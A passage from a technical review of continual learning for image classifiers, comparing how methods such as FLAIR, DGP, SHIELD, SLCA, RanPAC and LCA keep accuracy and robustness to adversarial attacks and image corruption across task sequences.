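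The ablation without stored images gives a similar result. On CIFAR-10, separate losses with distillation reached 15.8% under AutoAttack. Matching the response to perturbation raised this to 17.0%, and adding augmentation raised it to 20.5%. With the matching term, the measured change in the network's gradients on old images fell by about 40%, so the term does what Cho and colleagues designed it to do, but it adds little robustness on this dataset.

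The ER-ACE row is the most informative for anyone hoping that a cure for recency bias will also protect against attack. Compared with plain rehearsal, ER-ACE gained 11 points on clean images and lost four under attack. Cho and colleagues also report how much accuracy under PGD the older tasks lost after their own training, on average 58.0 points for ER, 23.1 for ER-ACE and 12.1 for FLAIR. If the last task is about as easy as the others, these figures and the final averages give a rough picture of each network:

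| Method | Attacked accuracy on a task just learned (%) | Attacked accuracy on older tasks at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ER | 71 | 13 |
| ER-ACE | 39 | 16 |
| FLAIR | 40 | 28 |

ER-ACE protected the old tasks hardly better than ER and learned new tasks much less robustly, probably because of the design of its loss. To classify a ship image correctly under attack, the model must score ship well above aeroplane, an old class, as well as above truck, a current one. ER-ACE's loss on current ship images leaves out aeroplane, so only the few stored images train the boundary between the two classes. FLAIR also leaves it out and learns new tasks no more robustly, but its distillation on perturbed images preserves more of the old tasks' robustness.

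The effect doesn't hold on every dataset. On SVHN, adversarially trained ER-ACE beat ER on clean images (78.4% against 57.8%) and under AutoAttack (26.7% against 17.5%). On CIFAR-100, the two were equally robust.

### Protecting gradients without stored images

*Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning* (Ru, Cao and colleagues, 2024) builds Double Gradient Projection (DGP) on an older method, Gradient Projection Memory (GPM). DGP protects old tasks by restricting how the weights may change, without replaying images.

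Let $X^l$ be the inputs to layer $l$ for images of an old task, one row per image, and let $\Delta W^l$ be the change in the layer's weights. If

$$X^l\,\Delta W^l = 0$$

in every layer, the network's outputs on those images don't change. DGP adds a matching condition for the gradients with respect to the pixels of the old images $X$:

$$\frac{\partial X^l}{\partial X}\,\Delta W^l = 0.$$

Together, the two conditions preserve the old predictions and their sensitivity to small changes in the image. If an earlier defence made the network insensitive to such changes, it should remain insensitive.

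Exact conditions would soon forbid every update, so after each task the program finds the few directions that account for most of $X^l$ and of its gradients. It stores these directions as the columns of a matrix $P$ and removes them from every later weight gradient $G$:

$$G \leftarrow G - PP^\top G.$$

If the old inputs to a layer all point along $(1, 0)$, an update of $(0.3, 0.4)$ becomes $(0, 0.4)$. This protects the old task but leaves fewer directions for learning the new one. Fewer directions remain with each task, which Ru and colleagues list as a limitation.

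The gradient matrix is too large to handle directly, so DGP sums the gradients over all pixels and preserves only the sums. This condition is much weaker, because a logit with gradients of 3 and −3 on two pixels has the same sum as a logit with zero gradients on both, yet an attacker can change only the first logit. Ru and colleagues found it sufficient in practice, and in their measurements the gradients on first-task images stayed more similar than with other methods.

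They trained the networks with a penalty on the loss gradient with respect to the pixels, a cheaper defence than PGD training. Each task had its own first layer and, in the tests on photographs, its own classifier, so the network needed the task number at test time. Accuracy under AutoAttack after ten tasks was as follows:

| Test | GPM (%) | DGP (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated digits | 68.8 | 81.6 | 10 |
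| CIFAR-100 | 34.4 | 36.6 | 10 |
| miniImageNet | 26.3 | 32.1 | 20 |

GPM uses the same defence but protects only the outputs, so the difference between the columns is how much the second condition contributes. This difference is large for digits and small for photographs of objects.

Ru and colleagues limited the attacks on photographs to 2/255, a quarter of the usual size, because at the usual size every method, including theirs, lost most of its robustness on a task after learning two or three more tasks. DGP therefore slows the loss of robustness to mild attacks but doesn't solve the problem that the rehearsal studies address.

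It is unclear how much clean accuracy DGP loses on CIFAR-100. The published table lists 48.0% accuracy on clean images and 67.2% under FGSM, which can't both be right, because an attack doesn't improve accuracy. A later paper assumes that the two columns were swapped, which would make clean accuracy 67.2%. But Ru and colleagues describe DGP as slightly worse than GPM on clean images, which matches the columns as printed.

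### Certified training with a hypernetwork

In the later paper, *SHIELD*, Krukowski, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) also avoid replay. They train networks whose predictions they can prove stable within a perturbation limit, which is a stronger aim than surviving known attacks.

The proof uses interval bound propagation. Instead of a single pixel value, the network receives the whole range from $x-\varepsilon$ to $x+\varepsilon$ and computes a range for every later value. For a layer with weights $W$ and bias $b$, the midpoint $\mu$ and radius $r$ of the range become

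$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r.$$

For example, let a logit be $2x_1 - 3x_2$, with pixel values of 0.5 and 0.2 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$. The midpoint is 0.4 and the radius is $0.02 + 0.03 = 0.05$, so the logit stays between 0.35 and 0.45 under any allowed perturbation. If the lowest possible logit of the correct class is above the highest possible logit of every other class, no allowed perturbation can change the prediction. SHIELD trains on this worst case, using the lower bound for the correct class and the upper bounds for the rest, and weights the resulting loss equally with the ordinary loss.

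To prevent forgetting, SHIELD uses a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. Each task $t$ has a short learned vector $e_t$, and the hypernetwork $\mathcal{H}$ with weights $\Phi$ turns it into a complete classifier for that task, $\theta_t = \mathcal{H}(e_t;\Phi)$. When training on a new task, a penalty keeps the classifiers that it generates for the old vectors close to what they were:

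$$\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\big\lVert \mathcal{H}(e_s;\Phi^*) - \mathcal{H}(e_s;\Phi)\big\rVert^2,$$

where $\Phi^*$ are the weights before the new task. No images need storing, only one vector per task.

The method also blends pairs of training images in proportions $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and shrinks the perturbation range for blends far from either original:

$$\varepsilon' = |2\lambda - 1|\,\varepsilon.$$

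A 50:50 blend gets no range, and a 90:10 blend gets 80% of the full range. Wide ranges tend to grow from layer to layer until the bounds become useless, and smaller ranges reduce this problem.

On ten-task CIFAR-100 with the task number given, SHIELD kept 63.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255, compared with 36.6% for DGP. SHIELD classified 67.5% of clean images correctly. On miniImageNet, it kept 57.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 32.1% for DGP.

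Most of that lead doesn't seem to come from the interval training. In the supplement to *SHIELD*, a version trained on CIFAR-100 with only the ordinary loss on blended images kept 56.6% accuracy under AutoAttack. The worst-case loss added 6.5 of the 26.5 points by which SHIELD leads DGP. On TinyImageNet, split into 40 tasks of five classes, an undefended hypernetwork kept 46.4% and SHIELD 51.8%. Generating separate weights for each task probably explains much of the rest, since it limits the forgetting that would otherwise undo the robustness. Differences in architecture may also contribute, because the DGP figures come from the earlier paper.

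A limit of 2/255 is also a mild test. When the one-step FGSM attack used 4/255, SHIELD's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 46.5%, and a stronger attack at that limit would presumably lower it further. Krukowski and colleagues attribute the drop to training with a smaller range of about 1.3/255. Their PGD results are less useful. On one digit test, the undefended hypernetwork kept 89.2% accuracy under PGD but only 12.0% under FGSM and 4.0% under AutoAttack, so the PGD attack in that test was far too weak.

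The theoretical guarantee also has a gap. Krukowski and colleagues state that an image keeps its certificate if learning a new task changes its logits by at most half of the certified margin. The condition as printed measures this change only on the unperturbed image. For a completely black image, where every pixel is zero, a one-layer network outputs $b$ whatever its weights $W$ are. $W$ could therefore grow, and the range $|W|\,\varepsilon$ with it, enough to destroy the certificate without changing the logits. The condition would be sufficient if it applied to the upper and lower bounds instead.

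Without the task number, most of the advantage disappears. The program then generates a classifier for every task, runs the image through all of them, and trusts the one with the least spread-out probabilities. The CIFAR-100 results in the supplement to *SHIELD* are:

| Method | Clean (%) | FGSM (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended hypernetwork | 21.2 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 10.6 |
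| SHIELD | 23.1 | 9.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |

SHIELD's clean accuracy falls from 67.5% to 23.1%, and cross-task errors account for the 44-point drop. SHIELD is ahead under AutoAttack and slightly behind under the two simpler attacks. Choosing a task by confidence also gives an attacker a new target, because the attacker only has to make one wrong classifier very confident. The certificate covers each task's classifier separately and doesn't protect the choice of task.

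### Which results are comparable

The table gives the main results under AutoAttack, except for joint training, where the result is under PGD. The clean cost is the drop in clean accuracy compared with the same learner under ordinary training, where the study reports it.

| Method | Test | Stored images | Limit | Attacked (%) | Clean (%) | Clean cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | all | 8/255 | 50.9 | 79.3 | 12.5 |
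| ER, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, class-incremental | 200 | 8/255 | 16.9 | 28.2 | 20.6 |
| Calibration and storage rule, TRADES | CIFAR-10, class-incremental | 200 | 8/255 | 18.4 | 43.3 | 5.5 |
| Calibration and storage rule, standard | CIFAR-10, class-incremental | 5,120 | 8/255 | 30.5 | 64.3 | 19.0 |
| TABA | CIFAR-10, class-incremental | 2,000 | 8/255 | 19.7 | 66.0 | 1.2 |
| FLAIR+ | CIFAR-10, class-incremental | 0 | 8/255 | 20.5 | 44.2 | not reported |
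| FLAIR+ | CIFAR-10, class-incremental | 2,000 | 8/255 | 30.1 | 61.3 | not reported |
| DGP | CIFAR-100, task given | 0 | 2/255 | 36.6 | 48.0 or 67.2 | unclear |
| SHIELD | CIFAR-100, task given | 0 | 2/255 | 63.1 | 67.5 | none visible |

The CIFAR-10 rows are roughly comparable, since they share the task sequence, the ResNet-18 and the perturbation limit. The results for adversarially trained ER are also consistent between studies. Under AutoAttack, Mi and colleagues report 16.9% with 200 stored images and 26.7% with 5,120, and Cho and colleagues report 17.7% with 500 and 23.9% with 2,000. However, the DER++ results are a reason not to trust small differences. DER++ reached 45.4% on clean images with 200 stored images in one study and only 27.8% with 2,000 in the other.

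On this evidence, FLAIR+ uses memory most efficiently. With no stored images, it is about as accurate on clean images as Mi and colleagues' full method with 200, and two points more accurate under AutoAttack. With 2,000 stored images, it nearly matches their result with 5,120. Even these last two results are about 20 points below joint adversarial training.

The losses in clean accuracy are hard to compare directly. With 200 stored images, the calibration method appears to lose little because ordinary rehearsal has already forgotten so much that there is little accuracy left to lose. With 5,120 images, ordinary rehearsal reaches 83.3%, and the calibration method lowers this by 19 points.

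The results for DGP and SHIELD can't be compared directly with FLAIR+'s. Classification is far easier when the network is given the task number and perturbations are limited to 2/255 than when it must choose among all classes at 8/255, so SHIELD's 63.1% doesn't show that it is more robust than FLAIR+, which scores 30.1%. A fair test would run SHIELD and FLAIR+ at 8/255 on the same task sequence, without the task number.

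## Do pretrained models change the picture?

Nearly all the networks discussed so far started from random weights. Much recent work starts instead from a vision transformer pretrained on a large set of photographs. The usual choice is ViT-B/16, which has about 84 million weights and turns each image into 768 features. It is typically pretrained on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, or ImageNet-21K, which has about 14 million images in 21,841 classes.

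Clean accuracy is far higher when training starts from a pretrained model. *SLCA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports 84.5% on ten-task CIFAR-100 for a ViT-B/16 trained with DER++ and 1,000 stored images. Deng and colleagues reached 37.0% with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch with DER++ and 500 stored images. The larger network and buffer account for some of the difference. ImageNet-21K, the pretraining dataset, also probably covers many of the CIFAR-100 classes, so they may not be entirely new to the pretrained feature extractor, or backbone.

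### Good features with a poor classifier

Freezing the backbone stops feature drift, so an image has the same features after the tenth task as after the first. But the classifier on top still learns one task at a time. McDonnell, Gong and colleagues (2023) warn in *RanPAC* that training it with ordinary cross-entropy risks task-recency bias even on frozen features.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much accuracy a better classifier can recover. They pretrained on ImageNet-21K and split each dataset into ten tasks. CUB-200 contains 200 bird species and Cars-196 contains 196 types of car. "Alignment" means retraining only the classifier after the last task, using a method explained below.

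| Training | CIFAR-100 (%) | CUB-200 (%) | Cars-196 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, one learning rate | 41.8 | 40.0 | 27.6 |
| Frozen backbone | 63.8 | 60.4 | 24.5 |
| Frozen backbone + alignment | 75.6 | 82.7 | 54.5 |
| Slow backbone | 88.9 | 68.1 | 49.7 |
| Slow backbone + alignment | 90.7 | 83.2 | 67.9 |
| Joint training | 93.2 | 88.0 | 80.3 |

On CUB-200, alignment raised accuracy by 22 points with a frozen backbone. The features were the same before and after alignment, so the classifier alone had caused the 22-point loss that alignment recovered.

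It's less clear how much of the lost accuracy was due to recency bias. Zhang and colleagues train only the current task's outputs. *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers* (Rao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the loss function for a similar set-up, in which the softmax covers only the current task's classes. As with SS-IL, this removes the usual cause of the bias but leaves the relative level of old and new logits undetermined. The resulting errors could favour any task, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

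### Realigning the classifier with sampled features

The "slow learner" part of SLCA (Slow Learner with Classifier Alignment) is a learning rate of 0.0001 for the backbone and 0.01 for the classifier, instead of 0.005 for both. This change alone more than doubled accuracy on CIFAR-100. At 0.005, the backbone overfits to each task in turn and loses the general features it had from pretraining.

For alignment, the method computes the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $\Sigma_c$ of each class's features while that class's training images are still available. Later it draws 256 artificial feature vectors per class from the Gaussian $\mathcal{N}(\mu_c,\Sigma_c)$ and retrains the classifier on all classes together. Every class contributes the same number of vectors, so there is no frequency offset. The statistics also come from all the training images of a class, which avoids the poor covariance estimates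 that Lanzillotta and colleagues found with small buffers. The full method also normalises the logits to counter overconfidence and reaches 91.5% on CIFAR-100, less than two points below joint training.

No images need to be stored, but the covariance matrices are large. With 768 features, 100 classes require about 59 million numbers, or 70% of the size of the backbone. Storing only the variance of each feature reduces this to 0.18% and lowers accuracy by at most 0.6 points on CIFAR-100.

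A slow backbone still moves, and the stored statistics then describe features that the network no longer produces. Rao and colleagues correct the statistics after each task. They run the current task's images through the backbone as it was before and after training, and fit a matrix $A$ that maps the old features to the new ones. The stored statistics then change to

$$\mu_c \leftarrow A\mu_c, \qquad \Sigma_c \leftarrow A\,\Sigma_c A^\top.$$

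If training has stretched one feature by a factor of 1.2, for example, the correction multiplies its mean by 1.2 and its variance by 1.44. A second version adds a small nonlinear part to the map. Combined with distillation, the method ended from 3.3 points below joint training to 0.5 points above it, across four datasets and two pretrained models. The map comes only from images of new classes, so it should work less well when the features of old classes move differently.

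Recency bias can also enter through the covariances themselves, as Rypeść, Trzciński and colleagues (2024), in *Task-recency bias strikes back*, found without using stored images or a linear classifier. Their classifier compares Mahalanobis distances, which measure how far an image's features are from a class mean relative to the spread of the class:

$$d_c(x) = \big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big)^\top \Sigma_c^{-1}\big(\phi(x)-\mu_c\big).$$

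In their experiments, the features of early classes varied in fewer directions than those of later ones. The Mahalanobis distance uses the inverse of the covariance matrix, so it greatly magnifies differences in directions with almost no variance. A difference of 0.5 from the class mean adds 0.25 to the squared distance if the variance in that direction is 1, but 25 if it is 0.01. Images therefore seem too far from old classes, and the classifier prefers recent ones.

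AdaGauss updates both means and covariances after each task and adds a loss that keeps the features from collapsing into a few directions. With a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, it reached 55.8% on ten-task CUB-200, while EFC, which updates only the means, reached 51.0%. The AdaGauss paper measured task-recency bias itself in a network trained from scratch, so these results don't show how strong the bias is in a pretrained transformer.

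Drift correction may also matter less after pretraining. In *Two-Way Is Better than One*, Xu and Krawczyk (2026) report substantially less forgetting with their alignment method when training from scratch, but call it only "competitive" on fine-grained datasets with pretrained models.

### Prototypes without gradient training

The other approach builds a classifier without gradient descent. The simplest version uses the average features of each class as its prototype, much as iCaRL's nearest-mean rule does. But with a frozen backbone, the program can average over every training image as it arrives, not only the stored ones, and the averages never go out of date.

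RanPAC improves on this in two ways. It first multiplies the features by a fixed random matrix $W$ and applies ReLU, which turns 768 features into 10,000 and makes the classes easier to separate with a linear classifier. It then corrects for correlations between features. Let $h$ be the expanded features of a training image. The program keeps two running sums and computes a score for each class $y$ from them:

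$$G = \sum_{\text{all images}} h\,h^\top, \qquad c_y = \sum_{\text{images of } y} h, \qquad s_y(x) = h(x)^\top (G+\lambda I)^{-1} c_y.$$

This is the exact solution of a regularised least-squares problem on all the data seen so far. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the classifier would be the same if the last task had come first. Recency bias is therefore impossible as long as the backbone stays fixed. (A class with more training images could still get higher scores, since $c_y$ is a sum and not an average, but that is true whenever the class appears.)

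RanPAC also has an optional first step, which trains a few added parameters on the first task and then freezes them. The result then depends on which task comes first, though still not on which comes last. McDonnell and colleagues report these final accuracies:

| Classifier | CIFAR-100 (%) | Cars-196 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest prototype | 83.4 | 37.7 |
| + correction for correlations | 87.0 | 62.2 |
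| + random projection | 89.0 | 66.0 |
| + adaptation on the first task | 92.2 | 77.5 |
| Joint training of the whole network | 93.8 | 86.9 |

On CIFAR-100, the simplest prototype classifier did better than the frozen backbone with alignment, which reached 75.6% in the SLCA experiments. The two studies didn't use all the same pretrained weights or training settings, so this is not a fair comparison of the methods, but it shows how much those choices matter.

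A frozen backbone can't learn features that later tasks need. *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) tries to combine a classifier computed by formula with a backbone that changes. It samples features from each old class's stored distribution, finds similar features among a set of anchor images, and uses the movement of those anchors to update the class's mean and covariance.

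### Local classifier alignment

In *LCA* (March 2026), Tran, Vargas and Than add a robustness term to classifier alignment. They freeze a ViT-B/16 backbone pretrained on ImageNet-1K and train LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the existing layers. Each task starts from the latest adapters. After training, they merge the adapters by keeping, for each parameter, the value that moved furthest from its starting point. The classifiers for earlier tasks no longer fit the merged backbone, so an alignment step retrains them all on sampled features.

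For class $i$, with feature vectors $z$ and $z'$ drawn from its Gaussian, the loss is

$$L_i = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ell(h,z)\big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z,z'}\Big[\big|\ell(h,z)-\ell(h,z')\big|\Big],$$

where $h$ is the classifier and $\lambda = 0.1$. The total averages $L_i$ over all classes. The first term is ordinary alignment. The second penalises the classifier for doing much better on one sample of a class than on another. Suppose two sampled "tiger" features have losses of 0.1 and 1.3. Their average is 0.7 and their difference is 1.2, so the pair costs $0.7 + 0.1\times1.2 = 0.82$. Two samples with losses of 0.7 each would cost only 0.7.

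The second term seems to give more weight to samples that fall far from their class mean and close to another class, although Tran and colleagues suggest that it limits the harm from them. In the example, the gradient has a weight of 0.6 on the harder sample and 0.4 on the easier one, instead of 0.5 each. With $\lambda$ above 0.5, the weight on the easier sample would be negative and training would increase its loss. That fits their finding that too large a $\lambda$ reduces accuracy.

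On clean CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, the alignment step raised accuracy averaged over the ten stages from 92.8% to 94.8%. In the same comparison, SLCA reached 93.7% and MOS, which merges adapters and selects among them at test time, reached 94.3%.

The corruption test covered all 19 types at all five severities. Alignment raised mean accuracy by more than two points and improved accuracy on every type. The paper plots the absolute accuracies but doesn't list them. The gain is about as large as the one on clean images, so most of it may reflect a better classifier. The comparison is rough, because the clean figures average over stages and the corruption test probably used the final network.

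In the third test, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on CIFAR-100-P, which contains small shifts, rotations, noise and similar changes. None of these perturbations is adversarial, so the test does not measure robustness to PGD or AutoAttack.

These robustness tests compare the full method with no alignment at all, and ordinary alignment might have achieved much of the same gain. On clean images, Tran and colleagues did separate the two:

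| Training | ImageNet-A (%) | VTAB (%) | Cars (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged backbone, no alignment | 66.5 | 84.6 | 70.1 |
| + ordinary alignment | 71.3 | 91.7 | 72.2 |
| + robustness term (full LCA) | 75.0 | 95.2 | 76.2 |

The robustness term added 3.5 to 4.1 points on these three datasets (VTAB is a mixed collection of image tasks). The appendix also reports that SLCA and MOS do better under corruption with the new loss. SLCA already includes ordinary alignment, so that comparison is more relevant to the robustness term, but the results again appear only as plots. The paper's results on clean images are also inconsistent. In the appendix, the modified versions beat the originals on every dataset, but in the main text, modified SLCA scores 89.0% on CUB-200 and the original scores 90.0%.

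A more basic reason to expect only a modest effect is that the robustness term encourages similar losses on features sampled from clean class statistics, which corrupted images don't have. *Mint* (Bao, Deng and He, 2025) studied CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. As corruption became more severe, CLIP's features varied less both within and between classes, and the loss of variation between classes was strongly correlated with lower accuracy. A classifier aligned on clean Gaussians never trains on features with this reduced variation.

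### ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A as training data

Papers on pretrained continual learners often report accuracy on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, and ImageNet-A contains natural photographs that ordinary classifiers get wrong. Hendrycks and other researchers designed both as test sets for models trained on ImageNet, so a high score from such a model is evidence that it can handle a shift it hasn't trained on.

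Continual-learning experiments instead take both training and test images from ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A. Zhang and colleagues divide ImageNet-R into 24,000 training images and 6,000 test images, so the learner trains on drawings of a class before it is tested on other drawings of that class. LCA's 75.0% on ImageNet-A therefore measures how well it learns difficult images rather than how well it handles an unfamiliar kind of image.

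The distinction is easy to miss because some papers describe such results as robustness. *CODA-Prompt* (2022) uses a version of ImageNet-R to show robustness to two "continual distribution shifts", one in the classes and one in the appearance of the images. Coping with changes during a training sequence is useful, but it is a different ability from classifying foggy photographs after training only on clear ones. A comparable test with ImageNet-R would have to train the learner on ordinary photographs of the 200 classes and show it the renditions only at test time.

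### Few tests under corruption, none found under attack

Prompt-based methods such as L2P, DualPrompt and CODA-Prompt freeze the backbone and train a small set of extra input vectors, called prompts, that adapt it to the current task. L2P chooses prompts for each image by comparing the image's features with learned keys. Corruption could therefore cause errors both by making the classes harder to distinguish and by leading L2P to choose the wrong prompts. Methods that select a separate adapter for each task have a similar weakness because, as Rao and colleagues point out, they depend heavily on identifying the task correctly.

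Published tests of pretrained continual learners under corruption or adversarial attack seem to be rare. Three arXiv searches covered prompt-based continual learners under image corruption since 2025; L2P, DualPrompt or CODA-Prompt on CIFAR-100-C at any date; and pretrained continual learners with prompts or adapters under PGD since 2025. They found LCA for corruption and no test under adversarial attack, though they may have missed some tests. The survey *Prompt-based Adaptation in Large-scale Vision Models* (2025) mentions one class-incremental method in its discussion of adversarial robustness, but that method uses adversarial techniques to reduce forgetting, not to resist attacks.

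Evidence from outside continual learning suggests that pretraining reduces the harm from image corruption but doesn't eliminate it. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a pretrained model can make it substantially more robust to shifts than training from scratch, but that even fine-tuning on corrupted images isn't enough when the images are badly degraded. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP's average accuracy on ImageNet-C is only 25.7%, including 55.0% under brightness changes and 13.0% under Gaussian noise.

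For adversarial attacks, a frozen backbone might be a disadvantage. Liu and colleagues found that old perturbations worked far better against PodNet, which keeps its features stable, than against plain fine-tuning. A frozen backbone's features don't change at all, and anyone can download the weights of common backbones. An attacker wouldn't need access to the learner's classifier to compute a perturbation that moves an aeroplane's features towards those of a ship, and training on later tasks wouldn't change those features. Prompts and adapters alter the features somewhat, so an experiment would have to measure how well the attack still works when they are used.
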